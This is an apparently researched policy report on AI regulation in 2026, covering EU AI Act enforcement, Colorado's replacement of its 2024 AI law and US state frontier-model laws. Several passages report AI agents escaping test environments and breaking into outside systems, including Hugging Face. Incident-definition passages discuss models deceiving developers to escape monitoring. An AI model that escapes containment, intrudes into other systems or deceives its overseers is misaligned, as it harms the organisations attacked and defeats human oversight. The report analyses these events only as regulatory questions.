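Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since 10 August and reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out the procedure for evaluating models. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the servers that host it, including more access than the provider's own staff have. It can also tell the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could see which tests they ran and prepare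 its next model for them.

The Commission can gather information, evaluate models and order measures before it opens the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures on prima facie evidence of a breach, in particular to keep a model off the market. Providers have at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The limitation period for fines is five years, far longer than most models stay in use.

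These powers are broad, but the AI Office prefers to start with talks. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

### The first formal requests

Press reports give different dates and numbers for the first use of these powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so this date is probably the most reliable. It also fits Euractiv's report of 26 August, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had acted that week. The Chinese technology site Huxiu gives a later date, 29 August, in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), but as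 the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests.

The numbers differ because the requests covered two subjects. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. A smaller group, some of the developers of the most advanced models, received questions about safety and security. Huxiu combined the two groups and reported that more than 30 companies were answering questions about systemic risk. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

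The copyright requests went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission left some providers out of the safety requests because it had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

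The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company cannot be fined for ignoring a simple request until the Commission repeats the demand in a formal decision, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Euractiv describes a similar process for the AI Office's letters, in which a company can be fined for not replying only after another request. A company could therefore gain some time by not replying, but this would harm its relationship with the regulator.

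The requests followed two incidents that became public in July. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, and that it sent formal requests after judging them insufficient.

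| Date in 2026 | Step | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First requests, on copyright and on safety and security | More than 30 on copyright, fewer on safety |
| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to two companies over their agents' break-ins | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| By 24 November | Further questions about the incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings | OpenAI and Anthropic |

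It is unclear whether the October reports concern new letters. The subjects Virkkunen listed in a speech in Dublin on 14 October match those of August, which suggests that Euronews was partly describing the earlier requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says the Commission sent the requests to these two companies in October and wanted details of the breaches and of any victims in the EU.

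The November questions were narrower. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts that advises the Commission held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and the monitoring of models.

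Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, so a case is likely but not certain. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, it had not fined any provider under the model rules.

### Do the rules reach unreleased models?

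Both incidents happened during testing, which the Act largely exempts. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) more generally excludes research, testing and development before release. A company becomes a provider under the model rules by placing a model on the EU market. Together, these provisions suggest that a company has no duties under Article 55 for a model it has never released, however dangerous the model is. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, and lawyers made the same point to Euronews in October.

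The Commission has several possible answers, of unequal strength.

The wording of Article 55 of the EU AI Act suggests that the duty to assess systemic risks begins before a model's release, because the article covers risks that may stem from development as well as from release and use. Including development would mean little if the duty began only after development ended. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can be months before release. A company could reply that the article describes where a risk comes from, and that the duty to assess it still begins at release.

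A better argument rests on the Commission's view that all later training belongs to the same model. On that view, if an escaped agent was running on a new version of a model and an earlier version is on sale, the model is already on the market and its provider is already bound by the rules. This would cover much testing, because companies often train several products from one pre-training run, but it would not cover a model from a new run that the company has not released.

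The Code also helps with OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed it and promised in its safety chapter to assess risks and secure their models throughout the models' lives, including during development. A voluntary promise can't extend the Act to a model that the legislature left out, but it does make it harder for a signatory to argue that nobody expected it to control its tests. According to a headline that Euractiv links to, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. That would not be a legal concession, but it would fit poorly with a claim that the Act is irrelevant to the break-in.

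The exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that left a simulation by accident fits this definition poorly, even though it attacked real companies.

Finally, the Commission can use the incidents as evidence about other models. If a company ran its released models with the same monitoring and weak containment, the Commission can ask whether it properly assessed their risks. Stanciuc reports a related theory among people familiar with the case, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Of the available routes, a case about released models looks safest, and a case about a model the company never meant to sell looks weakest.

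Timing is also a difficulty, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the duties applied but the power to fine did not. A company would argue that it should not be fined for conduct that nobody could penalise at the time. The Commission could avoid this dispute by focusing on any failures that continued after 2 August, such as an uncorrected, inadequate risk assessment.

The gap may matter more in future than it did in July. If the exemption is as wide as companies' lawyers suggest, a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own use has fewer duties than one that sells a weaker model. Recital 97 narrows the exemption a little by treating a provider's internal use of its own model as a release if that use is essential for providing a product to others. A model that writes the code of a commercial chatbot might therefore count as released, but one that only helps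 researchers train its successor probably would not. Only an amendment or a judgment of the Court of Justice could settle the question.

### Who does the work

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives nearly the same proportion for mid-2026. Even if all 72 people in the two teams worked on models, they would be fewer than half the 160 Pour Demain recommended for 2030.

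The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. These will probably add little capacity for enforcing the model rules, because 38 is also the net increase that the Commission estimated it would need for its wider supervision of AI systems.

The office can draw on its scientific panel, whose members can alert it to a risk and may carry out evaluations. Most have academic jobs, however, and can't replace full-time investigators. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk, concluded that the office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. The August requests only partly followed this approach, because more than 30 concerned copyright. Checking whether a company has published a form takes much less work than assessing how it contains an AI agent.

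### Dialogue or sanctions

The case for dialogue is that companies understand their models better than the AI Office does, and the Act doesn't specify what counts as adequate protection. Through dialogue, AI Office staff can ask about unfinished work and suggest changes before release, whereas in a formal case lawyers control what the company discloses, and the decision may come after the model has gone out of use.

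Companies have also given the AI Office information that they might have withheld from an adversary. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can turn promises a company makes during dialogue into binding commitments and close the matter without finding a breach, much as it does in competition cases.

Fines are a weaker deterrent than their size suggests. Suppose a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion would have to spend an extra EUR 20 million to contain its test agents properly. If it expected the maximum fine of EUR 300 million for a failure, a one in fifteen chance of being caught would justify the expense. If it expected a tenth of that, which seems more realistic for a first offence, the chance would have to be two in three. An order to keep a model off the market would cost the company far more than either fine, but the Commission would hesitate to issue one often.

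The critics object that a duty nobody enforces is in effect only a request. The training summaries are good evidence for this. The duty to publish one has applied since August 2025, the template is public, and compliance takes little judgement. Yet a year of dialogue did not secure compliance. Euractiv found that many developers had given only basic information or none, and some had not answered the Commission's informal questions.

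Dialogue also takes place in private. If the AI Office accepts a weak safeguard from one developer, that developer's competitors and the public do not find out, and no court reviews the decision. Article 55 then requires, in practice, whatever the Office's staff agreed to in a meeting. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

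Outside pressure makes it harder to tell whether the AI Office is being patient or is reluctant to enforce the rules. After the Commission announced a fine of EUR 890 million on Google under a different law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. If the AI Office now settles a case quietly, critics will suspect that it gave in, even if the settlement is good.

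The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, offers some support to both camps. Lawfare notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect and imposed no fines in the first year. Lawfare argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigate, but gives no measurements of this effect. The Commission issued its first fine, EUR 120 million for X, in December 2025, two years after opening the proceedings. At that pace, a case opened against an AI company in December 2026 would end in December 2028, by which time the company would have replaced the models concerned several times.

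Whether talks or formal enforcement work better probably depends on the duty. Where it is clear what a company must do, as with a missing training summary, more talks mainly reward delay, and the AI Office was right to move to formal requests. Where nobody yet knows what good practice is, as with containing agents that try to escape, both sides are likely to learn more from talks than from an early fine. In those cases the Commission could answer much of the critics' objection by making the resulting promises binding and publishing them. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". That period ends in early February 2027, shortly after the Commission is due to decide whether to open its first cases.

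## Repeal before the law applies: Colorado

Repeal removes a law's duties, while postponement only delays them. Legislatures often replace the statutes they repeal, and the effect then depends on how much of the old law the new one keeps. Companies that prepared early for the EU's high-risk rules will still need most of what they built, but Colorado no longer requires some of what companies built to comply with its 2024 AI law.

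### From signature to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. He had reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect (Forman, Glasser and Shah, *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*). Its duties were due to start on 1 February 2026.

More than a year before the act's start date, the software industry group BSA proposed a rewrite in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a marked-up copy of the act. A reform bill published by the Colorado General Assembly would have limited some duties to systems that make a decision or are the "principal basis" for it. The bill would also have delayed the attorney general's enforcement until January 2027, but it did not become law.

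Attempts to amend the act in the 2025 session failed, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. Legislators then passed Senate Bill 25B-004, which delayed the act's start to 30 June 2026 but did not change its duties. Another bill would have set the start at 1 October. Governor Polis set up a working group to draft a replacement.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened against the state. A magistrate judge stayed enforcement on 27 April. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls the order a temporary restraining order. That would normally mean the judge thought xAI had a fair chance of winning, but a stay need not mean this.

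Digital Policy Alert dates the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, to 1 May. The legislature passed it on 12 May and Polis signed it two days later, 47 days before the old duties were due to start.

Section 5 of the new act postpones nearly all of it, including the repeal, until 1 January 2027. The 2024 duties therefore formally began on 30 June 2026 and last until the end of December, but in practice they bind nobody. Besides the court's stay, Attorney General Phil Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports, and the 2024 act lets only the attorney general enforce it. A job applicant rejected in September 2026 had a statutory right to be told why but could not enforce it.

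### The two statutes compared

The table compares two acts of the Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and *Senate Bill 26-189*. Both regulate "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans, housing and insurance, and distinguish deployers from developers, who make or sell a tool.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools | Those that make a decision or are a "substantial factor" in it | Those that "materially influence" a decision |
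| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risk programme | Deployers must run one and review it regularly | None |
| Impact assessment | On deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | None, but companies must keep records for three years |
| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
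| Notice before the decision | To the person directly where possible, describing the tool and its purpose | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the tool's contribution, type and sources of data | Within 30 days, the decision and the tool's role, with more on request |
| Correction | Opportunity to correct wrong personal data | Instructions for doing so, but no right to correct opinions, predictions or scores |
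| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Penalties | Those for deceptive trade practices under state consumer law | The same, usually after 60 days to cure the breach |

The 2024 act required companies to look for discrimination and try to prevent it, while the 2026 act mostly requires them to tell people about the tool and give them a way to object. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with the two acts, because the 2026 act deleted the duty of care, which was the duty aimed at preventing a bad outcome. "Refines" accurately describes the changes to the notices, but not the changes to what companies had to do before a decision.

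The new act requires human review where it is "commercially reasonable" rather than "technically feasible," so a company can consider the cost of a review as well as whether it can offer one. But the act defines the review more strictly. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the tool's output.

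Neither act sets its own fines, so the maximum penalty did not change, but the chance of paying it did. Under the 2024 act, a company could defend itself by showing that it had found and cured the breach through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognised framework such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Under the 2026 act, if the attorney general thinks the company can cure the breach, he must first give it notice and time to do so. This gives companies less reason to search for faults themselves. The cure period does not protect knowing or repeat offenders, and its expiry in 2030 will make the act somewhat stricter without further legislation.

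The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the new act would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days' work a week. That year includes only six months of enforcement, and the department can also use its existing staff, but it seems unlikely to conduct many investigations on this budget.

### Where coverage widened

The 2026 act dropped several exemptions. The old law exempted banks and credit unions whose regulators examined their use of AI under equally strict rules. It also exempted systems approved by federal agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, systems approved by the mortgage companies that the Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises, and most work under contracts with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and NASA. Of these exemptions, the new act keeps only one for medical devices that the Food and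 Drug Administration oversees.

Banks and mortgage lenders gain the most new duties because their tools make consequential decisions every day, while software certified for aircraft hardly ever does. These duties are light, since a lender that already sends the rejection notice required by federal credit law may add the Colorado information to it. A summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists creditors among those who gain protections under the new law that were absent or underdeveloped before. But a bank that qualified for the old exemption has less protection under the new law.

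The new act also broadens the definition of a consumer. The 2024 act protected Colorado residents, and the new one also protects anyone a company evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado, such as a Texan applying to rent a flat in Denver.

Other changes narrowed the law. It no longer covers decisions about legal services, and it exempts hospitals and health insurers from most of its requirements, except for decisions about employment. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the new act has no size threshold. This does not widen the law, because the 2024 act excused small deployers only from the risk programme, the impact assessment and a public statement, which no one now has to produce.

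### One employer under both laws

Suppose a Denver logistics company with 300 staff uses software that scores job applicants. It receives 200 applications for a post, and a recruiter who sees the scores rejects 180 of them. Under the 2024 act, the company would have had to:

1. write and maintain a risk management programme
2. assess the tool's impact on deployment and every year after that, including any risk of discrimination
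3. publish a statement about the tool and how it manages the risks
4. tell applicants about the tool before it decided on their applications
5. give each of the 180 its principal reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, with a human reviewer if feasible
6. tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the tool had discriminated.

From January 2027, the company can post a notice on its careers page. It must write to the 180 rejected applicants within 30 days, describing the decision and the tool's role in it, and explaining how to learn more and what rights they have. Anyone who asks can get the tool's name and developer, the kinds and sources of data used, and instructions for correcting errors. They can also have a person reconsider the decision if that is commercially reasonable. The company sends the same number of letters under both laws, but the later law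 removes nearly all the work it would have done before rejecting anybody.

This matters most if the tool is biased, for example if it recommends 20% of men and 10% of women with similar qualifications. The yearly assessment under the old law would probably have revealed the gap, but under the new act the company may never calculate these figures. The company is still liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, and a rejected woman can sue under it. Courts must divide the fault between employer and developer, and contract clauses that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other are void. A cautious employer therefore still has a reason to test the tool. But the woman would first have to suspect discrimination, and the letter she receives need not contain any figures about other applicants.

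### Why the legislature replaced the law

Industry pressure is the most obvious explanation for the repeal, since it began well before the first delay and the new act contains concessions to several sectors. But companies did not get everything. The new act's "materially influence" test covers a hiring tool whose score was one factor among several, if the score affected the outcome. A "principal basis" test would have excluded that tool. The repeal also does not seem to be a simple defeat for the 2024 act's sponsors. Five of the nine legislators named on that act, including its lead sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, are also named on the replacement, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support. These five may have come to doubt their own law, or may have decided to write the replacement before someone else did.

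The 2024 act had drafting faults. A factor was "substantial" if it assisted in making a decision and was capable of altering the outcome, so an AI summary of a CV could count if a recruiter read it. The new act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person. Faults of this kind justify a narrower definition, but they do not explain why the legislature deleted the impact assessments, which it could have kept for the tools that remained covered.

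The lawsuit explains the bill's timing better than its content. The bill is dated four days after the judge's order, which is too short a time to draft a 24-page statute, and the governor's working group had begun work on replacing the law after the 2025 delay. The order removed the main argument for waiting, because the old law could no longer be enforced on 30 June. Federal hostility to state AI laws, including an executive order, probably added to the pressure, but it can't have started the process, because Polis had asked for changes when he signed the act in 2024.

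The best-supported account is that the governor and industry wanted a weaker law from the beginning and the court case helped them get it quickly. But the evidence for each party's motives is thin, and a legislator could have had all four reasons for supporting the replacement.

### Did the first delay make repeal more likely?

If the legislature had kept the start date of 1 February 2026 and Polis had still signed the replacement when he did, the duties would have applied for 102 days. Employers would have completed their first impact assessments, and the attorney general might have received the first reports of discrimination. Companies that had already paid to comply would have had less to gain from repeal, and some would have wanted their competitors to bear the same cost. Legislators would also have had some evidence of how the law worked.

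However, the demand for a replacement predated the delay and did not depend on it. The new date also suggests that the delay was meant more to set a deadline for the legislature than to give companies time to prepare. The original date fell a few weeks into the 2026 legislative session, and 30 June fell after its end, so the postponement gave legislators one full session to rewrite the law.

The demand for change had not been enough in 2025, though, when legislators could agree only on a new date. Without the delay, they might have failed again or passed a smaller amendment to a law that companies were already following. The delay therefore seems to have made full replacement more likely without causing it. We can't tell how much more likely from Colorado alone, because the lawsuit and the federal intervention came in the same few months.

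### The attorney general's rules

The new act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. The act takes effect on that date and does not require the rules to be finished first, although the law firm Davis Polk writes that it does. If the rules are late, the duties will start without them, as the EU's duties would have started without standards.

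According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed a first draft on 11 August and promised a revised one by 23 September. The revised draft is dated 6 October, and after the public hearing on 26 October the office had 67 days left to finish the rules.

The drafts would require more than a company might expect from the statute's wording, as the law firm Seyfarth noted about the August version. Under the October draft, a tool's output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it matched the outcome. If the Denver recruiter's software had given low scores to 170 of the 180 rejected applicants, the company would have to treat those 170 decisions as covered or show, for example, that the recruiter had independently reviewed the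 applications.

Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw argues that the presumption would cover a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption, and the statute expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions. Without one, the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

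Crenshaw has a stronger case on data sources. The draft requires deployers to name the sources of personal data and presumes that they know where their suppliers got it. Asking for names is a defensible reading of the statute, which requires disclosure of "sources". But the statute limits the duty to what the deployer receives from the developer, and a presumption of knowledge goes beyond that.

Business groups also want more time. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties under them. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and Crenshaw notes that this offer does not bind the attorney general later. But companies have known the statutory duties since May, and the cure period already gives most of them 60 days to correct a first mistake. A year's grace would also amount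 to a second postponement.

The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay think the draft rules are too weak. In joint comments, they call the rules a positive step but warn that deployers can use some provisions to evade responsibility. The deeper objection to the new act is that it deleted the duty of care. The rules can't fix this, because the attorney general may clarify the act's duties but can't restore a deleted one.

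An apparent numbering error in the act could help opponents challenge the rules. The clause that brings parts of the act into force early lists section 1706(6), on joining parties to lawsuits. The legislature probably meant section 1706(5), which grants the power to write rules on terms such as "materially influence". The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) rest on the attorney general's general power under consumer law, which should be enough to answer such a challenge.

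### What remains of the xAI suit

When Polis signed the new act, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the pending suit could delay the law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the date companies must start complying.

xAI's complaint concerned the 2024 act, and most of its target disappears with the repeal. To continue, the company would probably have to challenge the new duties to notify and explain. It has less reason to do so, because the new act does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid them. A lender or an employer, which must send the letters, would have more to gain from a new challenge.

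## Frontier model laws in US states, and federal pressure

Unlike Colorado's law, which covers tools that judge people, some state laws cover frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, and the catastrophes they could help cause. The governors of California and New York each objected to a strict version of such a law and later signed a weaker one. The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, and in June 2026, despite having no AI statute of its own, it forced a company to withdraw two models.

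### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to:

1. secure the model, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down fully, all before training began
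2. assess before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon
3. hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
4. hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
5. report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

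SB 53 kept the computing threshold but dropped the ban on risky releases and the requirements for a shutdown capability and audits. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to publish a report on each new model. As the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis, the bill sets no standards for these documents and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks.

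The state can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework, which makes the company's voluntary promises binding. This also gives the company a reason to promise little. But competitors, customers and journalists can read the framework, so a company that makes it too vague risks embarrassment.

Maximum penalties fell sharply from SB 1047 to SB 53. For a model with a computing cost of $500 million, SB 1047 allowed up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or threatened public safety. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $10 billion.

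California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has started training a frontier model, and large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of such models, normally every three months. A company that never releases its strongest model therefore still has duties in California, while its duties under the EU's AI Act are uncertain.

### New York's rewrite after signature

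New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, modeled on SB 1047, in 2025. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

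Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53, often word for word. The table compares the four texts but leaves out the rules for models derived from larger ones. Its last column is taken from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
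| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Above 10^26 operations |
| Who carries the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
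| Release of a risky model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Not banned | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Not banned |
| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | None | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
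| Application date | None | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after enactment | 1 January 2027 |

If the act became law on 19 December 2025, the date AGORA gives, the strict version seems to have formally taken effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed its replacement. Nobody had a reason to comply, since the governor and the legislature had agreed months earlier to withdraw it.

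Hochul's complaint about specificity was fair, because there is no agreed method for deciding when a risk of mass casualties is unreasonable. But the amendments replaced the ban and the duty to have appropriate safeguards with duties to disclose, rather than making the ban more specific. The legislature could have kept the ban and tied it to the developer's own published thresholds, which would have been much easier to check.

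The new threshold freed some companies from the act's main duties and brought some models under it. A start-up that spends $300 million on training and earns $50 million a year would have had every duty under the original act. Under the amended one, it only has to publish a basic report on each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements. Neither state's law sets a fine for a start-up that ignores these duties, because the penalty clauses in both apply only to large frontier developers. Dropping the $100 million cost test widens the range of models covered, because as computing gets cheaper, more models will pass 10^26 operations for less than that.

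New York's law is somewhat stricter than California's. Besides meeting the shorter reporting deadline, large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay the office's running costs. The office may also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so a large developer's duties could grow without another vote in the legislature.

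### What counts as an incident

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both required companies to report a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", and the theft or escape of a model's weights, if either showed an increased risk of critical harm.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover the theft of weights, or a loss of control, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. They also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident with more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only incident they cover without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, and only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

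SB 53 was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. No one was physically injured, so the break-in was reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way, which is arguable at best. Under either of the older texts, a model attacking a real company without instructions would almost certainly have been a reportable incident, and the 72 hours would have started when OpenAI learned of it.

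The older texts already excluded most minor misbehaviour by requiring evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This weakens the argument for the narrow definition, which is that a broad one could overwhelm a small state office with minor reports. Under the narrow definition, the state will mostly learn of serious failures after people have been hurt. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and a very low number would be hard to interpret.

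### Illinois and the combined effect

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds it very similar to the California and New York laws, except that it also requires independent audits, which check each year whether a large developer complies with the act. Part of the act, including whistleblower protection, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

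SB 1047 would have required audits, as would earlier drafts of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The requirement has now returned, starting two years later than it would have under SB 1047. An auditor can show that a company failed to do what it promised, which outsiders rarely can. But if the company's framework is weak, an auditor who checks compliance with it may find little to object to.

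Law firms disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. The second description fits frontier model developers better because they release the same model across the country, and Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois. The definitions in California and New York also match closely. Developers will probably follow the strictest rule on each point, which means reporting incidents within 72 hours from 2027 and undergoing audits from 2028.

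If one state narrows its bill, another can still adopt the dropped provisions, but only while Congress leaves states free to act.

### Attempts to displace state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending law, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican lawmakers tried again in November, circulating wording to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed.

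On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

The executive order does not void any state law. Under the US Constitution, only the Constitution itself, treaties, statutes passed by Congress, and regulations that agencies issue under those statutes displace state law. An executive order instructs the president's own officials, and a judge cannot use it to strike down SB 53 unless a statute backs it. EPIC has made this argument against each federal move since December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

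The Justice Department must therefore argue that a state law breaches existing law, such as the constitutional protection of free speech or of trade between states. It could lose, but the threat of a suit affects a state's decisions before any judgment. If California's attorney general found that a developer had broken its framework, a successful case would bring in at most $1 million per violation, while a federal challenge could take years to fight and put the whole statute at risk. The attorney general might reasonably let a minor violation pass. A state that depends on the broadband money has a further reason for caution.

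There is little evidence so far that the order has had this effect. Federal intervention helped stop Colorado's old law, but the state's politicians already wanted to replace it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more. Illinois then passed the strictest of the three frontier laws. The order does not seem to have deterred legislators, but its effect on enforcement is harder to judge because attorneys general rarely announce decisions not to sue.

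### The pre-emption bill

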